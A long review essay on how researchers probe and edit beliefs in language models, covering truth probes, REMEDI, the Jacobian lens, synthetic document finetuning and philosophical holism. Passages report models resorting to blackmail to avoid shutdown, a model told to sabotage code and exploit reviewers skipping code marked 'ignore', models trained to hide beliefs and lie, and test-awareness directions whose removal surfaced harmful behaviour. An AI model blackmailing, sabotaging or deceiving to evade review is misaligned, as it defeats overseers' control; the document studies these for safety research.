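To find the right hidden states, Marks and Tegmark started from a prompt that asked for a verdict on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The replacements that moved it were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the states at the end of the statement held a judgement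 about the whole claim.

Their simplest probe needs only two averages. If *μ*⁺ is the average hidden state for true statements and *μ*⁻ the average for false ones, then

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

where *x* is a new hidden state, measured from the overall average, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with averages of (1, 0.5) for true statements and (−1, −0.5) for false ones. The direction *θ* is then (2, 1). A new statement at (0.5, 0.4) gives a product of 1.4, and the probe calls it true with probability 0.80. Subtracting *θ* moves the state to (−1.5, −0.6), and the probability drops to about 0.03.

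That subtraction changes the probe's answer by construction. To test whether it also changes the model's answer, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and let the run continue. They used Spanish translations as the test statements and took the directions from other kinds of text. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or called true statements false as confidently as it did false ones.

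| How the researchers found the direction | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages, city statements and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Burns method, same statements | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
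| Difference of averages, probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three probes for truth classified the translations about equally well, but on the smaller model the difference of averages was far better at changing the verdict. So a probe can be accurate without finding the direction that most affects the model's verdict.

The last row complicates the result, because its direction came from non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings and still changed many verdicts, perhaps because true translations are also the probable ones. But probability can't explain everything the truth probes detected. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. On datasets of sentences like this, probes trained on probability did worse than chance. By contrast, probes trained on number comparisons classified more than 95%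 of the Spanish translations correctly in both models.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of why a model would track truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Identifying which kind of text it has been given helps a model predict the rest. The transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its running state. In this small model, at least, that separation depended on facts already stored in the weights.

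The same truth direction serves many contents, so it isn't the vehicle of any one belief. It contains nothing about Seattle, and adding it to the network's running state can change whether the model treats a claim about cities or about Spanish as true. In the adding machine comparison, it is closer to part of the mechanism.

### Four tests for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's broader objection applies to better probes too. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled, unambiguous claims, and for such claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate being true from being "commonly believed". The same doubt arises when researchers use a probe to judge whether an edited model believes its new fact.

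In reply, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a representation can meet by degrees. The first is accuracy. If a model has beliefs, many of them should be true on questions whose answers it has had every chance to learn, because true beliefs would help explain why it performs so well. A probe should therefore classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but it needn't get Keynesian economics right, since nobody can say what the right answer would be. The labelled probe that failed on negation was chosen only for accuracy.

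Coherence concerns how the verdicts fit together. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". If it represents both "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", the same method should also work on the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, because the Burns method searched for it and still proved fragile, and because what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as the truth.

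Uniformity requires one way of reading the hidden state to work across subjects, so that a probe for city locations also works for the sizes of numbers. The evidence is mixed. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter version the two kinds of statement shared a direction. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a partly practical criterion. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then find it hard to read its beliefs on a new subject.

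The last criterion, use, is the most demanding. It requires the model to draw on the representation as a thinker draws on a belief. Suppose a prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something else, perhaps the newspaper. The verdict-changing experiments are some evidence of use, but they tested only the model's direct answers about whether a statement was true, not whether it would act on the changed verdict.

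Models that conceal their beliefs are a harder test for any probe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested 31 open models that lied because a prompt gave them a motive, and 13 reasoning models trained to have hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified by reading the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations improved with model capability on the prompted lies, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on those models, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

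### Editing one entity at a time

Researchers can use a truth direction to change whether a model treats a statement as true, but to change what it attributes to a particular person or place, they need to alter the hidden state for that entity. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduces a method for this called REMEDI, tested mainly on GPT-J. In one example, the prompt mentions Anita's law office, but the model then calls her a nurse, failing to use the correct information in the prompt.

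REMEDI takes the hidden state *h*ₑ of the entity's name and the average hidden state *h*ₐ of a phrase that describes the attribute, such as "is a lawyer". It replaces the first with

$$z = h_e + W h_a + b$$

Hernandez and colleagues trained the matrix *W* and the vector *b* on 5,000 examples, so that the altered state would make the model produce text consistent with the attribute. The same *W* and *b* then work for new people and attributes. Each edit changes a single token at a single layer.

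Given one sentence from a person's biography, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first among 28 options 55% of the time, and editing with REMEDI raised this to 71%. Without the biography, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5% to 66%. The researchers had trained REMEDI only on names without biographies, so they took its success in both settings as a sign that the model represents knowledge from training and knowledge from the prompt in a common form, which is what the state view would predict.

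On CounterFact, REMEDI's edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% for stating the new fact in the prompt. They changed none of the answers about neighbouring subjects, whereas ROME changed about 21%. REMEDI left those answers unchanged largely because it applies each edit only where the model is processing the chosen name.

Other facts about the edited entity were more likely to change. When the researchers edited GPT-J to say that the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field was opera, the model described him as a composer born in Venice. The change of birthplace could count as damage, or as a sensible guess about where an opera composer was born.

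Hernandez and colleagues made the CounterFact edits at layer 1, well before the middle MLP layers that causal tracing had identified in GPT-J. A vector inserted that early can affect every later layer, but its success doesn't show that the model normally represents an entity's location there. The method was also a weak probe. Its predictions of which CounterFact questions the unedited model would get wrong had a correlation of only 0.26 with the actual errors, compared with 0.93 for a classifier trained directly on those errors.

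### The Jacobian lens

The most detailed evidence for the state view comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words that state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

The lens starts from a derivative, which measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer *l* and token *t* would alter the final layer's state at that token or a later one, *t′*. The researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand texts:

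$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by *J*ₗ, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to score its vocabulary, produces a ranked list of words. Averaging *J*ₗ over many texts is important because a single text would mix the model's general readiness to say "spider" with the role the idea of a spider played in that text.

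Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, so the researchers could measure how much of the hidden state lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swap the two amounts. For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" (invented figures) would then have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

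They repeated the experiment on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new middle step became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs, and that the effect didn't come from the direction for "ant" already containing some "6".

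Another experiment tested whether one representation serves several purposes. The researchers replaced the representation of France with that of China in the same way for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered for China each time. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This is well short of complete control, but a vector that merely triggered one particular answer would not have produced these results.

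Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the hidden state the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many separate processes can use. Typically about 25 words are active in the J-space at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

Much of the model's processing bypasses this workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was processing a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it evidently had other information about the language that the swap didn't change.

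The Space Needle fact may be a case of this kind. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts. The detailed results are less clear. Suppressing the J-space barely changed scores on one multiple-choice knowledge test but sharply reduced them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Still, an editor who changed only the J-space might alter what the model infers from the Space Needle's location without changing its direct answer, "Seattle".

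Researchers can also steer what a model takes to be true about its own situation, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. One approach is to record hidden states for prompts that suggest each situation, take the difference between the averages, and add or subtract it during a run. Gurnee and colleagues instead used the lens, which sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This result is closer to the umbrella test than a changed verdict is, because the model's conduct changed and not just its description of the facts. The removed directions may also have had other functions.

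### From concepts to beliefs

Replacing France with China changes which country the model is reasoning about, but it doesn't change any belief about either country. The experiment depends on those beliefs, because the model needs its belief about China's capital to give that city as the answer.

Chalmers argues that finding concepts inside a network is not enough to identify its beliefs. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding a whole proposition is not enough either, since the system might want it to be true rather than believe it. He proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to identify both the proposition and the system's attitude to it. The long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

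The proposal has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson's version allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Researchers studying a neural network are closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter, since they can inspect every weight and activation. Chalmers also allows for looser, "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have, so that researchers needn't first settle whether AI systems have minds.

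Current methods supply parts of such a log. The Jacobian lens finds concepts without anyone having to guess them in advance, but it doesn't show how they combine into a claim. A truth probe comes closer to detecting an attitude, but only towards sentences the researcher supplies. REMEDI ties an attribute to an entity but doesn't identify the model's attitude towards the resulting claim.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly separate whether language models have internal representations from whether they have stable dispositions to act. On their account, beliefs and desires require both. They argue that the models do have robust internal representations, and they reply to sceptics who think the models only recombine or memorise text, or who object that words mean nothing to a system without senses. They found the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive.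 Smolin and Wilder later tested for such dispositions by predicting models' decisions from an inferred degree of belief.

### How long the changes last

All these edits change activations, so they last only while the researcher applies them. Afterwards, the only possible trace is text the model wrote during the edit, which may remain in the current conversation and influence later output. Hernandez and colleagues count the edits' temporariness as an advantage, since users can choose when an edit applies. But it also means that an edit changes an active judgement and leaves the standing belief unchanged.

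The new state can arise without help only if something in the weights produces it. Gurnee and colleagues achieved this with ethical principles, though not with facts. They trained a model to state the principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards it behaved better even without an interruption, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in its hidden states. When they removed those representations during a run, most of the improvement disappeared.

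## The view that beliefs have to be taught

GPT-J learned where the Space Needle is by predicting texts that mention it, such as travel guides and news reports, and this training adjusted weights throughout the network. Defenders of the learning view think a new belief has to be learned in much the same way. They accept that researchers can change one belief and leave most others alone, but not by rewriting a single entry. Replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" in one matrix doesn't change what the model believes about the nearby hotels, the skyline or the reason for building the tower. Training the network on evidence for the new claim can adjust these connected beliefs too.

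A bare claim also leaves too many of its consequences unspecified. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, consider the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. If an editor inserts only that law, the model has no way to tell whether a year on Earth would have a different length or something else would keep it the same.

The obvious objection is that training has worked poorly as a way to edit beliefs. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on single false sentences, the model began to give the new answer to almost any question of that form. A defender of the learning view can reply that one isolated sentence is poor evidence for a claim, and that better text would teach the claim without changing the answers to other questions. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) tests that reply.

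### Writing the evidence

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. One of the paper's test claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual advice is 350°F.

The process begins with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, good bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter. A language model extracts a list of key facts from this description. For each fact, it suggests types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and turns each type into more specific ideas. It writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and consistent.

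Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the implanted belief. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. This suggests that consistency among the documents matters, as it would if the model were treating them as evidence.

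The researchers then train the target model on the documents as if they were more of its original training text. Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents for most of their experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Slocum and colleagues, working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short fixed tag in front of every synthetic document. For a document with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, training minimises

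$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid \text{tag}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model learns what follows the tag without learning to write the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model mentioned the implanted claim too readily when answering unrelated questions. The tag signals when such material is likely, and the model learns from the web pages that most text has nothing to do with cakes.

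This restraint can weaken the training's effect on behavior. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used SDF to give models unusual habits, such as bringing up animal welfare, and found that a tag lowered the strength of the habit by 12.8 points out of 100. A model can also learn a claim well enough to repeat it when asked and still ignore it while working on a task. So researchers who need the model to act on the claim sometimes omit the tag and the web pages, or write documents that resemble the task more closely. They also have to check the documents for repetition, because a model that writes thousands of them tends to reuse the same invented names and phrases.

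Slocum and colleagues tested whether the cake claim affected other tasks by asking the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Neither request resembles the training documents. Across 24 false claims, the models usually used the implanted claim in tasks like these, but less reliably when it was egregiously false.

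Plausibility mattered in the earlier experiments too. Wang and colleagues tried to implant false versions of events from after the model's training data ended, false versions of events from before that date, and claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a cubic law of gravity. In their strictest test, the model was given descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to choose which was more likely. Belief in the false world was strongest for the later events, weaker for the earlier ones, and weakest for the claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had been taught the cubic law used it to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when shown both laws. Claims of this last kind didn't seem harder to implant in the more capable of the three Claude models they compared, but those models date from 2024.

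These results are roughly what one would expect if the documents worked as evidence. A reader with no opinion about an event will accept consistent reports of it, but a reader who knows some physics won't give up the inverse square law on that basis alone. Wang and colleagues also compared synthetic and real documents about true events that the model had not yet learned of. The synthetic documents implanted the beliefs about as well as the real ones, and sometimes better.

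### Why varied documents work better than paraphrases

Older fine-tuning methods also trained the model on more than one sentence, but mostly by rewording the claim. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with training on paraphrases of the universe context and found that the diversity of SDF's documents was a major reason it generalized so well.

Diverse texts probably work better than paraphrases because the network can learn to predict paraphrases from their similar wording. If every training text gives the baking temperature in a sentence about baking temperatures, the network can predict the texts by linking that kind of sentence to "450". A recipe, an oven manual and a complaint about burnt icing have little wording in common, so the network can predict them better by changing something that all those predictions depend on. Its answers to other questions about baking will depend on it too.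 The comparison shows that diversity helps, but it doesn't establish that this explanation is correct.

Documents can also include explanations, which don't fit in an edit in the form of subject, relation and object. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a report on work with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, builds on earlier evidence that a model may generalize better if the documents explain why it should behave a certain way instead of only describing the behaviour.

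### Teaching a model to accept claims from its prompt

SDF normally requires a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to use a single training run to teach a model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. Their method also allows a direct comparison between how a model treats a claim it has only read in a prompt and how it treats one it has learned from documents.

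Sutradhar and Roger had a language model invent about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas and then write several hundred documents for each claim they used. In training, each document followed a prompt that contained its claim inside the tag, and only the document counted towards the loss. They trained the main model, based on the open Qwen3-8B, on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims. They added documents about true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag. Without these additions, the model often asserted the false claims even when the tag was absent.

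The tests used claims the model had never trained on. To count as believing a claim, the model had to act on it and present it as its own knowledge, without a remark such as "the provided facts say" in its answer or its written reasoning. The original model almost never met this standard. When it went along with a false claim in the prompt, its output nearly always mentioned where the claim had come from.

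On simple questions, belief in unseen claims rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average. The number of documents per claim made less difference. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, the share of answers that met the full standard was 0.21 with one document per claim, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

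The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which may have made them easier. On claims from two public datasets, the share of answers that used the claim without citing the prompt was about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and about 0.6 after training on 4,000. A larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, mostly learned to follow the tag. It went along with unseen claims about 90% of the time, but the share of answers that didn't cite the prompt never exceeded 0.2.

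Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the 8-billion-parameter models with the Jacobian lens. At the point where a model had just finished reading the claim, they counted how many of the ten words the lens ranked highest were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the averages over the middle layers:

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
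| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false claim | The claim it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false claim | A false claim it did not learn | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | False, not in training | 0.013 |

The original model represents a false claim in its prompt as false, even though it may answer as if the claim were true. A model that has learned the same claim from documents doesn't represent it as false, and neither does the model trained to accept tagged claims. This is some of the clearest evidence for the learning view, because the models are given the same prompt text and differ only in their training.

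But the training may also have weakened the signal itself. When false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the falsity count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. In the model trained to accept tagged claims, the falsity reading for an individual claim was almost uncorrelated with whether the model would defend that claim.

The method did worst at defending a claim. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then told it that authoritative sources contradicted the claim. The original model still held the false claim after both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Models that had learned a single claim through ordinary SDF kept the claim more often. They also did better on questions that took the true fact for granted, such as which ferries offer the best view of New York's skyline when the model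 is supposed to believe that New York is in the Himalayas.

To stop the model citing its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of the model's own answers earn a reward. An answer earned the reward if it treated the claim as true and never mentioned the tag, even in the written reasoning. Afterwards the lens was more informative about individual claims, in that the model less often defended those with a higher falsity reading. The model also matched ordinary SDF on some of the tests. The researchers warn against reading much into its scores, because they had trained it on nearly the same thing they measured. It may have learned to keep quiet about the tag without believing the claim any more strongly. One failed run shows how easily that could happen, since the model scored a perfect 1.0 for belief after its written reasoning had shrunk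 to almost nothing.

They also tried the method in a simulated office where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A tagged claim that the situation was real had no clear effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a case where documents were unnecessary. They had a model with instructions to sabotage code, and they wanted it to believe that human reviewers skip any code marked "ignore". Stating this in the prompt was enough to make the model use such marks.

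Prompt-conditioned training complicates the view that beliefs have to be taught in one respect. After this training, a sentence in the prompt is enough to give the model a new belief of sorts without further documents, and the belief disappears when the sentence is removed. The training documents taught the model a general way of treating tagged claims, which is part of the mechanism, while the prompt supplies the content. Ordinary SDF puts the content itself into the weights, which may be why beliefs acquired that way hold up better when challenged.

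### Moving a taught belief to another network

SDF produces a set of numbers, the difference between the weights before and after training. Although the optimiser determines which weights change, a researcher can save that difference and add it directly to a network's weights.

The saved difference is usually a set of low-rank matrices, because most SDF experiments train with LoRA, which leaves each original matrix unchanged and learns a low-rank matrix to add to it. With rank 64, the setting Sutradhar and Roger used, the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the number in the full matrix. ROME also adds a low-rank matrix, but only in one layer, and that matrix has rank one and is calculated with a formula.

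Nutter and colleagues took advantage of this. Developers usually train a base model on large amounts of text and then post-train it to be a chat assistant. SDF would ideally come between the two stages, but then every new set of documents would require another round of post-training. The researchers instead trained the base model on the documents, saved the weight difference Δ, and added it to the finished assistant. They call this grafting. In terms of the two models' weights,

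$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side describes the ideal order, with documents first and post-training second. Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the base model and 2.5 in the assistant, and training the base model on the documents moves it to 2.3. The graft sets it to 2.8. This matches the ideal procedure only if post-training would also have added 0.5 when starting from 2.3, which isn't guaranteed.

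Grafting often works in practice. On five false claims, grafted versions of Qwen3-14B scored 82 out of 100 for belief, compared with 93 for ordinary SDF on the assistant and about 10 for the untouched model. Grafting also did much less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to tell which other things are real. The developers of the open OLMo-3 models released a version from each stage of training, and one weight difference learned before post-training could be added to every later version. The habit it carried was weaker, scoring 42 compared with 57 when the researchers trained the final chat model directly. Nutter and colleagues conclude that what the documents teach is "largely orthogonal to what post-training changes", which would mean that a belief's content can be added separately from at least some of the mechanisms that use it.

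Their other results limit that conclusion. In one experiment, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on documents about good values before post-training. After instruction training, it still resorted to blackmail in 31.5% of trials of a test scenario, compared with 37% for a version that had not been trained on the documents. When the researchers instead added the effect of the documents to the instruction-trained version, the rate was 1.2%. This shows that post-training had interacted with the earlier training and largely undone it, so the effects of the two don't simply add up.

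Conversational training was harder to graft. Training on bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and Qwen3-14B did so 15% of the time after direct training. Grafting the same training had almost no effect at normal strength, and the researchers had to triple the weight difference to reach a similar rate.

The similarity between the two networks also matters. *Graft organisms*, a public collection of such weight differences, includes several learned at successive stages in the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. One from the end of the first stage had essentially no effect on the finished chat model, while one from shortly before the end of training worked as well as direct training. Each comes from a single training run, so the pattern is tentative. It suggests that a weight difference carries its content only in a network similar enough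 to the one that learned it, and so isn't a belief by itself.

Adding a saved weight difference to a model is as direct an intervention as ROME. But researchers can't yet write down the difference for "cakes bake at 450°F" without first training a network on the claim. Once a network has learned a fact, they can look for its location in the weights. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) traces the recall of fine-tuned facts partly to attention and partly to the feed-forward networks in the last layers before the model's prediction. Those layers come well after the middle layers that ROME edits, so a taught fact may have a location in the weights, but not the one where a locate-then-edit method would have put it.

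## The view that there is no separate belief to edit

All the methods described so far try to insert a single claim into the network, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Defenders of the pattern view doubt that anyone can insert a belief on its own. They make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, about content, is that a state counts as the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle only if it fits with a great many other beliefs. The second, about vehicles, is that a network may spread each fact across weights that also carry many other facts, so that no part of the network is specific to the Space Needle.

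### A brother in Cleveland

The argument about content is best known from a thought experiment in Dennett's *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975). The paper examines the idea that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in its own code, which a scientist might one day learn to read. Dennett reasoned that anyone who could read the code should also be able to write in it. So he imagined a scientist (a neurosurgeon in other versions) who can rewire a brain as delicately as he likes and tries to give a man called Tom the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland.

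Tom is in a bar when a friend asks whether he has any brothers or sisters. He mentions the brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may be startled by what he has said and take it back. Or he may say that he doesn't know the name, deny knowing anything else about the brother, and insist "I am an only child and have an older brother living in Cleveland." In the first case the supposed belief disappears as soon as Tom thinks about it. In the second he is repeating a sentence that he can't connect with anything else he thinks. Dennett concludes that the scientist hasn't given Tom a new belief in either case.

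He claims that the scientist could implant this belief, but only by also implanting many others that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many. In his essay collection *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) describes a version in which the surgeon gives Tom a large stock of connected beliefs and wipes out others. Tom then says that his brother is called Sam and recalls incidents from their childhood, and it may be a long time before he notices a contradiction.

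A colleague suggested to Dennett that Tom, the patient, might unconsciously invent a web of beliefs to protect the new one. When Dennett retold the story in the video *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, he had the patient improvise a brother named Alfonso, a taxi driver with a wife and two children. Edited language models sometimes do something similar. After GPT-J was edited so that Euler worked in opera, it also changed his birthplace to Venice.

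*Brainstorms* also makes the stronger claim that a belief is something the believer has endorsed because it conforms with the rest of their beliefs. If so, a surgeon can at most insert a suggestion and remove obstacles to accepting it. Whether the suggestion persists as a belief depends on how it fares against conflicting evidence, "not on the strength of any sutures". By this standard, no change to a weight matrix, however precise, could by itself give a model a belief.

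That requirement is open to dispute. Dennett quotes the philosopher Antony Flew, who held that belief depends on how someone is disposed to act now and in future, not on how they acquired those dispositions. If Flew is right, the questions in the bar are still a good test, but a surgeon whose patient passes it has implanted a belief.

The example also favours Dennett's conclusion, because having a brother affects so much of a person's life story, while many facts have fewer connections. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads aloud that Balzac was married in Berditchev, and the line stuck in Dennett's mind. If offered a thousand dollars to say correctly where Balzac was married, he would answer Berditchev, yet he denies that he believes it. A model that answers "Paris" after an edit, and can do nothing more with the fact, may be in the same position. A less demanding philosopher could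 say that Dennett does believe the line, weakly, and that an editor should expect to be able to insert isolated facts like this one.

### How beliefs depend on one another

Dennett defends holism, the position that beliefs come in systems and can't exist in isolation. Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson had given two different reasons for thinking so.

Quine's reason is that experience tests beliefs in groups. When an observation conflicts with what someone expected, they can restore consistency by giving up any of several beliefs. In 1970, Quine and Joseph Ullian described beliefs as a web. Those at the edge are easy to overturn and those at the core are much harder, though none is beyond revision. Changing the tower's location from Seattle to Paris therefore leaves open, for example, whether someone moved the tower or it was always in Paris and the guidebooks are wrong.

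Davidson's reason is that a belief's content depends on its place among other beliefs. Suppose a system assents to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" but denies that the Space Needle is a structure and that Seattle is a place. For Davidson, too little would remain to make any of the system's beliefs about the Space Needle, so even its assent wouldn't express a true belief about it. Similarly, an edit that disturbs enough related beliefs could change what a belief means, not just whether the model holds it.

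Dennett also argued that the brain must hold some information in a form other than sentences. People believe that New York is not on the moon and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, though most have never considered either. Such beliefs are endless, so a brain can't store each one as a sentence. It could store a core set of sentences and use a mechanism to derive the rest, but that mechanism would need information about what follows from what. If that information were also stored as sentences, the brain would need a further mechanism to use them, and so on without end.

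If a language model is similar, its belief that the Space Needle is not on the moon is not stored as a separate entry that an editor could find. Changing a stored fact can affect such beliefs only through whatever mechanism derives them.

### Sixteen facts in one small network

Holism about content is compatible with storing beliefs separately. Believing that the car keys are in the refrigerator requires knowing something about keys and refrigerators, but someone with that background could gain or lose this one belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, grant this but argue that certain neural networks lack even that much separation. They conclude that if human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument from neural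 networks against the existence of beliefs.

The argument depends on a claim about common sense, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. It has three conditions:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and common sense uses contents to explain and predict. People who see a dog nearby, for instance, typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
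- Each belief plays a causal role of its own in producing behaviour and further beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate the last condition with Inspector Clouseau. A butler claims he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to that conclusion. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

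To show how a network might violate these conditions, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They gave it coded versions of ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs".

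Older computer models of memory gave each statement its own labelled node, so adding a statement meant adding a node. Network B had no extra part for the added fact. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and the differences didn't correspond to that fact.

According to this argument, no part of Network A represents "Dogs have fur" and nothing else, because each weight helps to encode many statements and information about each statement is spread over many weights. Beliefs in the network are therefore not discrete. It also makes no sense to ask whether the network used "Dogs have fur" to reach a particular answer, because there is no separate item that could have been active or idle. Networks A and B both hold the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature of their weights or units that amounts to holding it. Nothing in such a network therefore fits the common-sense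 idea of a belief. If human memory works the same way, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat.

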